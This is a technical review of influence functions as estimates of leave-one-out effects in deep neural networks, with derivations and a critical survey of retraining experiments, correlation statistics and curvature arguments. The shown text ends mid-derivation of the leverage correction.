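# The fragility of influence function estimates in deep neural networks

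## What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates, to first order, how a trained model's parameters, or its loss on some input, change when the weight of one training example changes slightly. Extrapolating linearly until that weight reaches zero gives an estimate of what would happen if someone deleted the example and trained the model again. The method is attractive because it avoids the retraining. Testing each example in a training set of 55,000 by deletion takes 55,000 training runs, while the influence function needs one trained model and some linear algebra.

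Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can move a result. Jaeckel wrote about the idea in 1972 under the name "infinitesimal jackknife", and Hampel in 1974, according to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019). It became widely used in machine learning after *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), and one example from that paper shows what people want from it. Koh and Liang removed 20 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, to predict whether patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to explain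 these errors, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed the influence of every training patient on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

For models this simple, the estimates tend to agree with retraining. In deep neural networks they often do not, and researchers disagree about whether the problem is the estimate itself, the quantity being estimated, or the retraining runs used as a check, a dispute that depends on details of the formula.

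### From a weight to a formula

Let the training set hold n examples z₁, …, zₙ, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Training minimizes the average loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

and ends at parameters θ*. Any penalty on large parameters (regularization) counts as part of the loss. Now pick one example z and take an amount ε off its weight, so that training minimizes J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) instead. At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = 1/n the example has dropped out of the average, and what remains is the loss on the other n − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. The response function gives the trained parameters for each ε:

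r(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

So r(0) is θ*, and r(1/n) is what retraining without z would produce. The query q is the test example whose loss we want to explain. The leave-one-out effect is the change in its loss, L(q, r(1/n)) − L(q, θ*).

Finding r(1/n) exactly means retraining. The influence function uses the slope of r at ε = 0 instead, and that slope has a closed form. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive it from the fact that the gradient vanishes at a minimum. For every ε near zero,

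∇J(r(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.

This stationarity condition pins r(ε) down without giving a formula for it. By the implicit function theorem, though, if the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at ε = 0, the solutions close by form a single smooth curve, and one may differentiate the condition along it:

[∇²J(r(ε)) − ε ∇²L(z, r(ε))] r′(ε) − ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears. What is left of the bracket is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ*, which describes its curvature. Hence

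r′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient on the right points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z keeps the parameters from moving in that direction, so removing z lets them move that way. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move less in directions of steep curvature, where the loss on the other examples would rise quickly, and more in flat directions, where it would hardly rise.

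Following the slope for the full distance 1/n gives the estimated parameter change, (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). The chain rule then carries it over to the query's loss:

estimated leave-one-out effect = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Throughout this report, a positive value means that removing z would raise the query's loss, so z helps on that query, and a negative value means that z hurts. Koh and Liang instead define ε as added weight, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula and makes positive scores the harmful ones. The review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keeps their sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the same sign as this report but leave out the factor 1/n, which does not change any ranking.

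### Four numbers

The mean of a short list is a simple example of a trained model. For the data 0, 0, 0, 4 and the loss ½(θ − x)², the average loss has gradient θ − 1 and second derivative 1, so the optimum is θ* = 1 and H = 1. Removing the 4 moves the optimum to 0, a true change of −1. The influence function estimates this change by multiplying the gradient of the loss on the 4, which is 1 − 4 = −3, by H⁻¹ = 1 and 1/n = ¼. The result is −0.75, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

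The full response function here is r(ε) = (1 − 4ε)/(1 − ε). Its slope is −3 at the start and about −5.3 by the time the 4 has lost all its weight. The curve steepens because the 4 contributes a quarter of the objective's curvature as well as pulling on the mean. As its weight falls, the objective flattens and the mean moves further for the same change in weight. The influence function extrapolates from the initial slope and estimates a change of −0.75. Dividing this by the curvature that remains after the removal, ¾ instead of 1, gives the true change of −1. This calculation is a single Newton step, and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that such a step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. It needs a new inverse for each removal, whereas the influence function can reuse one inverse for all of them.

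Estimating the change in a query's loss adds a second straight-line approximation, because that loss is also a curve. For a query of 2, removing the 4 raises the loss from ½ to 2, a change of +1.5, and the estimate is +0.75. For a query of 0, the loss falls by 0.5 and the estimate is −0.75. Both estimates have the correct sign, but the first is half the size of the actual change and the second is 50% too large.

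The gap closes as the amount of data grows. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is 4/3 with four numbers and 100/99 with a hundred. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) gives the general version for linear and logistic regression, where the Newton step is 1/(1 − h) times the influence estimate. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's fitted value for an example responds to that example's own label. In a mean, every example has leverage 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1).

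In an ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters d, so the average is d/n, and what matters is the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. For logistic regression on random Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that when one random example is removed, the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step scales as d^(3/2)/n², while the Newton step's own error scales as d/n², up to logarithmic factors and for d far below √n. Their companion paper, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), reports the same dependence on real data. On film reviews with 512 features, influence estimates were accurate when examples far outnumbered features and got worse as the training set shrank. On 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, the estimates fell short of the true effect unless the regularization was strong. All of these models are convex,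 with a single optimum, so an overparameterized model can give poor influence estimates even without the special difficulties of neural networks.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument leans on four conditions.

1. The objective has a unique optimum for each ε, so that r(ε) is a function at all.
2. Training has reached that optimum, so that the gradient of J at θ* really is zero.
3. The curvature at θ* is positive in every direction. Otherwise H may have no inverse, or θ* may not be a minimum.
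4. The change is small enough for the slope at ε = 0 to hold all the way to ε = 1/n.

The loss must also have second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose "hinge" loss has a kink where those derivatives don't exist. The influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removing training points. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth approximation for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining reached 0.95.

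The consequences depend on which condition fails. If only the fourth fails, as with the four numbers, the leave-one-out effect is well defined, but the estimate is inaccurate. If the first fails, the effect itself may not be well defined. Suppose one writes the mean of the four numbers as a sum of two parameters, θ₁ + θ₂. Every pair that adds up to 1 is then optimal. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the direction in which one parameter rises as the other falls, so H⁻¹ does not exist, and the parameters reached by retraining depend on the starting point. This is harmless here because all the optima make the same prediction, but a neural network's optima can differ in what they predict for a query.

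Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first three conditions once training has converged. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually do not, because their loss often has flat or negatively curved directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. Researchers usually deal with the curvature by damping, which adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before inverting it, but damping has side effects.

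### Computing the inverse

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so forming it explicitly is impractical. Two shortcuts make the formula usable. First, one can multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Second, one can compute H⁻¹∇L(q, θ*) once per query, then score every training example by taking the dot product of that vector with the example's gradient.

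An algorithm that approximates H⁻¹v from such products, for a given vector v, is called a solver. Conjugate gradient, the older choice, looks for H⁻¹v as the t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, and goes through the whole training set at each iteration. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016) introduced LiSSA for convex problems in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. It uses the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, cut off after some number of terms, and at each step replaces the full Hessian with one computed from a few randomly drawn examples. For a single parameter with curvature ½, the series is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which soon approaches 2. With curvature 0.01, it takes about 460 terms to come within 1 percent of the answer. Zhu and Cangelosi report that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, and they favor a newer method, EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature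 layer by layer in a form that takes little computation to invert. Both older solvers fail when there is negative curvature, because the expression that conjugate gradient minimizes then has no minimum and the LiSSA series grows without bound.

### The check against retraining

To test an influence function, researchers remove examples one at a time, retrain, and compare the measured changes in the query's loss with the estimates, usually by reporting a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of estimated and measured values lie to a straight line, with 1 meaning that they lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman correlation applies the same measure to the ranks of the values. The two can differ widely. Suppose the estimates for four examples are 1, 2, 3 and 100 and the measured effects are 3, 2, 1 and 100. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99 because of the one large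 value, while the Spearman correlation is 0.2. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) say Spearman is often the better choice because the usual purpose is to rank examples by importance.

Neither correlation shows whether the estimates are the right size. If one removes each of the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 in turn, every estimated change in the mean is three quarters of the true change, yet both correlations equal 1. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they removed groups of training examples from logistic regression models. The Spearman correlations were 0.89 to 0.99, but most of the estimates were too small, some by a wide margin.

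Koh and Liang ran the first well-known checks of this kind in machine learning. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one, one at a time. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the measured changes in both size and order. This was true for both conjugate gradient and LiSSA, although the LiSSA run drew fewer samples than there were training images.

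Koh and Liang's second check used a convolutional neural network trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. With 2,616 parameters, the network was small enough to retrain many times. It did not meet the conditions above: it had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters. This is called warm-start retraining, while cold-start retraining begins from the original initialization. The Pearson correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.86.

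A correlation of 0.86 is a good result for a model outside the theory, but the test was easy. It covered only the images that the formula ranked highest. Warm-start retraining also favors agreement because it begins at the same parameters where the formula takes its slope. According to Koh and Liang's analysis, unfinished training adds roughly the same shift to the parameters whichever image is removed. Pearson correlation ignores a common shift, so the estimates could all be off by a similar amount and still give 0.86. Three years later, Basu and colleagues described this network as one of the few deep networks on which influence estimation had been shown to work, and they set out to test whether larger networks would give the same agreement.

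## Leave-one-out tests on deep image classifiers

Basu and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's check with larger networks. They began with a similar small convolutional network of about 2,600 parameters and added five standard image classifiers. LeNet, an early convolutional network, had 44,000 parameters. VGG13 and VGG14 have more layers, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have more still, with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters in its standard form. They trained on MNIST, this time in full, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

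Basu and colleagues trained each network and chose a query, either the test image with the highest loss or one with the median loss. They estimated the training images' influence on that query, using LiSSA as the solver, and picked the 40 images with the highest scores. They removed these images one at a time, and after each removal ran warm-start retraining for 6 percent of the original number of steps. Then they correlated the 40 estimated effects with the measured ones.

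They trained the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, at the same strength of 0.001 throughout. For the highest-loss query they also ran the test on networks trained without it. The Spearman correlations for that query were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
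| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

(Basu and colleagues left out the small network on CIFAR-10 because it classified those images poorly.)

The MNIST results gave influence functions their reputation for being unreliable. With weight decay, the correlation fell from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50. For the median-loss query, it was 0.82 for the small network and no higher than 0.35 for any of the others.

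The estimates look better on CIFAR-10. With weight decay, four of the five networks had Pearson correlations above 0.6 at the highest-loss query, although only LeNet and VGG13 had Spearman correlations that high. At the median-loss query, VGG13's correlation was still 0.63, while ResNet-50's fell to 0.09. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but its effect on CIFAR-10 was mixed. Without it, VGG13's correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and ResNet-18's from 0.42 to 0.69, while LeNet's collapsed.

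Oddly, the same architectures do better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which is the easier dataset. Basu and colleagues suggest that networks of similar depth are less overparameterized on CIFAR-10, though they concede that the precise reasons are hard to establish. Since MNIST has more training images than CIFAR-10 (60,000 against 50,000), and so fewer parameters per image, their suggestion would have to mean that digits are so easy to fit that most of the network's capacity goes unused. Results are not always better on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, they tested a ResNet-18 on five queries and several initializations and found much lower correlations than on CIFAR-10. A trial on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, also gave low correlations, below 0.15.

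### How much 40 removals can show

A correlation over 40 points is a rough measurement. If the true correlation is near zero, the standard error is about 0.16 (one divided by the square root of 39), so chance alone will often produce values of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction. ResNet-50's 0.22 on MNIST is therefore compatible with no relation. The test also can't rank the larger networks. LeNet's 0.51 and ResNet-50's 0.22 differ by about one and a half standard errors after Fisher's transformation, and VGG13's improvement without weight decay is less than one standard error. The gap between the small network and ResNet-50 is nearly five standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. So the evidence for the steady decline with depth that Basu and colleagues describe on MNIST comes mostly from the contrast between one very small network and all the others.

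The results for the larger networks are more informative when taken together. On MNIST with weight decay, five networks and two queries give ten Spearman correlations, all positive, with an average of 0.29. If the correlations were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 0.05. So the estimates in these networks seem to carry some information about the measured effects, but far too little to rank 40 images.

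These standard errors account for sampling error in the 40 pairs but not for the choice of query, which may matter more. Basu and colleagues returned to the small network, trained on a tenth of MNIST as in Koh and Liang's original check, and tested a set of high-loss queries with 100 removals for each. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. Sampling error with 100 removals is too small to explain that range, so the estimates were better for some queries than for others in the same trained network. Comparing two architectures at a single query each therefore mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of the query.

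Basu and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would have helped, but each query takes forty retrainings at 6 percent of the original steps, which equals 2.4 full training runs. They ran one check with eight queries spread over the range of test losses. The small network on a tenth of MNIST had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78, while a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had 0.15 and 0.11. These two results are better evidence for a real difference than any single row of the table, although both the dataset and the architecture differ between them.

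On the small network, Basu and colleagues also removed 100 images from around the 30th percentile of influence scores. Agreement with retraining was much worse for these images than for the top scorers, even with weight decay. The formula may be less accurate for such images, but their scores also lie close together, so even a small error can change their order. If the estimates and the retraining results have a correlation of 0.6 over a whole dataset, the correlation drops to about 0.35 in a slice where the estimates vary half as much, even if the errors stay the same size. Poor agreement among lower-scoring images hardly matters for inspecting the few most influential images, but it matters a great deal for ranking the whole training set, because most images have small scores that are close together.

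Selecting images by score also excludes any image with a large true effect but a low score, so the correlation can't reflect these errors. Removing images at random avoids this problem. When Bae and colleagues later removed 20 randomly chosen MNIST images per network, they found no consistent agreement between influence estimates and retraining, although 20 removals give an even rougher estimate of the correlation than 40.

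Selecting images by absolute score creates a different problem. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) selected images this way when they repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, so the 40 images in a test could include both strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones. If 20 were helpful and 20 harmful, and the estimates got every sign right but ordered the images at random within each group, the Spearman correlation would still be about 0.75. A high correlation in such a test may therefore reflect little more than correct signs.

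Epifano and colleagues saw the same drop despite this generous selection. They ran each test ten times with a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, always at the highest-loss query, and computed influence from only the last layer's parameters. The correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The original study's poor MNIST results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of its particular runs. Its encouraging CIFAR-10 results are more doubtful because they did not reappear, although using only the last layer may have contributed to that.

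### Comparing each method with itself

All these tests treat retraining as the reference, so it matters whether retraining gives consistent results. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, checked this on two easy tasks: telling the digits 0 and 1 apart with 1,000 MNIST images, and telling the letters A and B apart with about 800 images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. Their convolutional networks classified 95 to 100 percent of the test images correctly. Because the networks were small, they could invert the damped Hessian exactly, which ruled out solver error.

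They trained pairs of networks that differed in only one respect: the initial parameters, the order of the training data, or the batch size (the number of examples per training step). For each network, they computed the effect of every training image on each of 200 test images, once with influence functions and once by removing the image and retraining from that network's initialization. Then they correlated the results between the two networks in each pair.

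When the two networks started from different initial parameters, their leave-one-out effects on MNIST had an average Spearman correlation of 0.037, and their influence estimates had one of 0.014. Changing the data order or the batch size gave similar results. The highest correlation for either method was 0.147, and no correlation exceeded 0.02 on CoMNIST. The rankings were a little more stable for the most influential images. The two networks shared 19 percent of the top tenth of MNIST images ranked by leave-one-out effect and 26 percent ranked by influence function, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

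This puts a low limit on what any fixed list of scores could achieve. Leave-one-out effects from two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.043 here, so even a perfect list of each image's average effect would correlate with a single run at only about 0.2, the square root of 0.043. The limit does not strictly apply to an influence function, which starts from one particular trained network and could in principle capture effects specific to that run. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's comparison can't show whether it does, because they compared each method with itself across networks. The tasks are also an extreme case. Removing one zero from a thousand images will hardly change a network that separates zeros from ones almost perfectly, so there is little effect for retraining to detect.

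Averaging over many networks should help if the instability is random variation around a stable effect. Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged the scores over 20 networks, did the same for another 20, and correlated the two averages. For leave-one-out effects on MNIST, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.24 with single networks to 0.60, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13. This pattern would arise if a few images had large, repeatable effects and the rest had no repeatable order. For influence functions, the correlation between the averages was still essentially zero, and on CoMNIST neither method improved. Unstable retraining therefore can't fully explain the poor results, since the influence estimates were also inconsistent, even after averaging.

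Other scoring methods were far more stable. Grad-Cos, which scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 across initializations. Stability is a poor guide to accuracy, though, because a method that gave every network the same arbitrary scores would have a correlation of 1. Karthikeyan and Søgaard therefore proposed a test with a known answer. They stamped a small pattern on 100 training images of zeros and relabeled them as ones, so that the network would learn to classify images with the pattern as ones. They expected the stamped training images to be the most influential for stamped queries.

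On MNIST, influence scores averaged over 20 networks singled out the stamped images, as did every other method tested. On CoMNIST, influence functions failed, but Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn, which adds up an example's effects over the course of training, succeeded. Influence functions can therefore sometimes identify a group of images with a strong shared effect even when their ranking of individual images is close to random.

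### Tiny changes to the query image

In this literature, "fragile" can also mean that influence scores change when the query is slightly altered. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer to distinguish roses from sunflowers on 1,000 images. They then kept the network and its training data fixed and searched, for each of 200 test images, for an imperceptible change that would rearrange the influence scores but keep the predicted class.

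Small changes to a query image that alter its influence scores are easy to find because the query enters the influence formula only through its own gradient, ∇L(q, θ\*), and everything else in the formula stays fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues differentiated the scores of the three most influential training images with respect to the query's pixels, then shifted every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowered those scores. With a shift of 8 units per pixel, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about 10 units had much less effect, lowering the rank correlation to 0.8. In one case, the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" increased, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

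These results do not show whether the estimates agree with retraining. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a method can be correct for both images, because the network may respond differently to two nearly identical inputs. This is quite likely in their setup, because training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, the setting where influence estimates track retraining best. If they had retrained without each image, the measured effects might well have changed order in the same way. The result is still a warning to anyone who shows users influential examples as an explanation, since an adversary could choose the explanation without changing the prediction. Better curvature estimates or longer training runs would not remove this problem.

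### The argument for fragility

The case that Basu and colleagues make against influence functions in deep networks comes down to a short argument:

1. Influence functions are meant to predict the leave-one-out effect.
2. Retraining without the example measures that effect.
3. In deep networks, the estimates and the retraining results disagree.
4. So influence estimates in deep networks are unreliable.

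The argument looks sound if one grants everything before the conclusion, and later authors have mostly attacked it by denying one of the premises.

The disagreement between influence estimates and retraining is the finding that has held up best. Epifano and colleagues reproduced it in larger networks, even though they reject the conclusion drawn from it, and Bae and colleagues found it with random removals. But it doesn't apply to all deep networks. VGG13 on CIFAR-10 had fairly high correlations, between 0.63 and 0.79, in every setting that Basu and colleagues tried. The experiments support the claim that agreement is often poor in large networks and can't be predicted from the architecture alone.

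Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions, as computed in practice for neural networks, do not predict the leave-one-out effect. In their view, the estimates are accurate for a network that has to stay close to its current predictions and parameters. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, also reject the leave-one-out interpretation, but they argue that two training runs with slightly different losses drift apart over time, so the formula can predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps. Both groups accept that the correlations are low but dispute what this means. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, still describe the leave-one-out effect as the target of influence functions.

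Other replies question retraining as a measurement. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude from their unstable results that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard. They add that removing an example alters every later state of the network, so the final change in loss also includes changes in how the remaining examples affected training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, one retrained network isn't enough to separate the effect of the deletion from random variation between runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that this noise pulls measured correlations toward zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, they estimate that the variance of the noise is typically 3.4 times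 that of the signal, even when they remove whole subsets of the data.

Epifano and colleagues also blame the measurement, for two more specific reasons. First, they argue that retraining from the trained parameters may not work as intended in larger networks. In their MNIST network, the query's loss fluctuated during retraining, which they took as a sign that the network had left the minimum where it started. Basu and colleagues had defended this shortcut, reporting that retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations. Second, Epifano and colleagues argue that Spearman correlation is misleading. They show two sets of results with the same correlation of 0.85, one in which the estimates match the measured effects up to scale and one in which they deviate badly. This example works against their argument, because it gives a reason to distrust high correlations but doesn't excuse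 low ones.

It matters in practice which premise fails. If influence functions measure something other than the effect of deleting an example, their estimates may be accurate, but a developer who wants to know that effect needs another method. If single retraining runs are too noisy, the low correlations don't show whether the estimates are accurate, and only a less noisy measurement can. Basu and colleagues also retrained just once per image for the small network, yet found a correlation of 0.87. Noise could still explain the lower correlations for larger networks if those networks vary more from run to run, or if a single image affects them less. In either case, network size, which Basu and colleagues thought caused bad estimates, would also cause bad measurements.

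## Network depth, width and weight decay

Influence estimates agreed with retraining much better in a small image classifier than in larger ones, but those networks differed in more than size. Basu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Networks for this task are small enough to compute the full Hessian and invert it exactly, so solver error can't explain any disagreement with retraining.

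Each network was trained for 60,000 steps of gradient descent, until it converged. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. Training flowers were then removed one at a time, with 7,500 steps of warm-start retraining after each removal, and the results were compared with the influence estimates for the most influential sixth of the training set. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and by a depth of eight it had fallen markedly. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the LiSSA approximation lowered the correlations only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

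A sixth of the training set is at most 25 flowers. Even with so few, the difference between 0.97 and 0.508 is more than four standard errors, but the difference between 0.82 and 0.56 is less than two. The evidence on width is a little stronger than that suggests, because Basu and colleagues report a consistent decline over the widths in between. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001 before inverting it. The two networks in the weight decay comparison therefore differed in more than the penalty.

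### Does high curvature cause the error?

Basu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more sharply curved losses, which make the first-order expansion less accurate. In the Iris networks, as depth increased, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose and the estimated sizes of the parameter changes matched the actual sizes less closely, especially beyond five layers. They also report that raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 in a deeper network substantially lowered the curvature and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. They attribute the decline in accuracy only partly to curvature.

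A large top eigenvalue can't cause the error by itself, though. Multiplying every loss by ten, including the penalty on large parameters, makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian ten times as large, but the same parameters still minimize the objective for every ε. The response function and the error of its first-order approximation therefore stay the same.

Taking the expansion one step further shows what does matter. For a model with a single parameter, the part of the true change that the influence function misses, as a fraction of the estimate, is approximately

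ε L″/J″ − ε J‴L′/(2J″²),

where the primes mark derivatives at θ\*, L is the loss on the removed example and J is the training loss. The first term is the example's share of the total curvature. The second depends on J‴, which measures how quickly the curvature changes as the parameter moves. The curvature J″ appears only in the denominators, so if nothing else changes, more of it makes the error smaller.

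Proofs for convex models with many parameters support the same conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins summarize earlier bounds on the error of a Newton step. These bounds grow with the rate at which the Hessian changes and with the cube of the size of its inverse. The flattest direction determines the size of the inverse, and the bounds do not depend on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

High curvature may still be a symptom of the real problem if networks with large top eigenvalues also have curvature that changes quickly. The weight-decay experiment can't settle this, because weight decay both adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue, which matters most in flat directions, and moves the optimum to smaller parameters, where the loss has a different shape. Basu and colleagues did not vary the top eigenvalue on its own.

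*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) applies the curvature argument to a different loss, connecting the estimation error to the sharpness of the loss on held-out data, particularly when the training data are noisy. Sharpness in this loss is a more plausible direct cause, since the influence function also treats the query's loss as linear, and that approximation gets worse when the query's loss curves strongly relative to its slope.

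### A wider range of networks

Bae and colleagues varied network size over a much larger range, training fully connected networks on a tenth of MNIST. They first used two hidden layers of 16 to 8,192 units each, then 1,024 units per layer with depths from 1 to 15. They split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into several components. One is the linearization error, which comes from using a linear approximation of the response function instead of the function itself.

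The linearization error fell as the networks became wider, in line with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Depth had no strong relation to any component. The two studies clearly agreed only on weight decay, which shrank every component when it was increased.

The two groups' results on width appear to conflict because they measured different quantities. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining. The linearization error instead compares them with a network that has to stay close to its current predictions and parameters, so it leaves out most of the difference between the estimates and retraining. In a 1,024-unit network on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found a linearization error that rounded to zero at three decimal places, while the outputs from cold-start and warm-start retraining differed by about 0.2 on average. Widening a network can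 reduce an error this small without making the estimates agree any better with retraining.

Bae and colleagues also measured distances between network outputs rather than correlations, and a distance can shrink while a correlation falls. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates equal these effects plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between estimates and effects is 0.89. If a wider network halves the errors but shrinks the effects to a tenth of their size, the correlation drops to 0.37. This difference in measures could reconcile the two results, but neither study tested whether it does.

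The conflict over depth is harder to resolve, because Bae and colleagues found no strong relation with depth even for the components that involve retraining. Their test has the advantage of averaging over randomly removed examples instead of selecting those with high scores. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each network, which makes it less likely that deep networks gave poor estimates only because they were poorly trained. But they did not report how the correlation with retraining changes with depth, so the decline on Iris could be real. Depth may cause poor estimates, but present evidence does not establish that it does.

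### Very wide networks

Theory allows a test at much greater widths. As a network gets wider, each parameter changes less during training, and in the infinite-width limit the network's output becomes a linear function of those changes. With a squared-error loss, training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Here that measure is the neural tangent kernel.

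Kernel regression has an exact formula for what the model would predict without a given example. Zhang and Zhang (2021) used this formula in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* to predict leave-one-out effects in two-layer networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units. They trained the networks on 5,000 images from two classes, either sevens and nines from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and checked the predictions by retraining without each of the 40 most influential images. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects rose with width, from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

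A network can have far more parameters than training examples and still respond predictably to the removal of one image. But Zhang and Zhang trained only the first layer and penalized any movement away from the initial parameters, which largely removes the problem of having many different optima and made their networks easier to predict than most. Their proof also requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of training examples. For 5,000 images that is more than 10²⁹ units, ignoring constants, so the proof doesn't cover the experiments, even though the predictions were accurate.

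*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) extends the result to infinitely wide networks with three hidden layers or three convolutional layers. Its method gave accurate estimates for ten random test images even after half the training images in every class were removed.

The usual influence function does worse in the same setting, and Zhang and Zhang explain why. In a very wide network, the true effect of removing an image depends on the error the network would make on that image if it had never trained on it. The influence function instead uses the trained network's error on the image. That error is close to zero when the network has almost memorized the image, so the estimated effect is too, even if removing the image would change other predictions considerably.

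Zhang and Zhang prove that the estimate misses at least a fraction κ/(κ + s) of the true effect, apart from a term that is usually small, where s is the strength of the penalty and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between training examples. If s equals κ, the estimate misses at least half the effect. This lower limit falls to a tenth when s is nine times κ, and approaches the whole effect as s approaches zero. They also found larger relative errors for images that resemble few others in the training set. A network has to memorize these images, and they are often the ones a developer most wants to find.

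### The leverage correction

The same error occurs in linear regression, where a short calculation explains the factor 1/(1 − h) given earlier. Let example i have features xᵢ, label yᵢ and loss ½(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)², and let A = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which is n times the Hessian. Consider removing an example with features x and residual e, its label minus the model's fitted value. The gradient of its loss is −ex, so the influence function estimates a parameter change of

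−e A⁻¹x.

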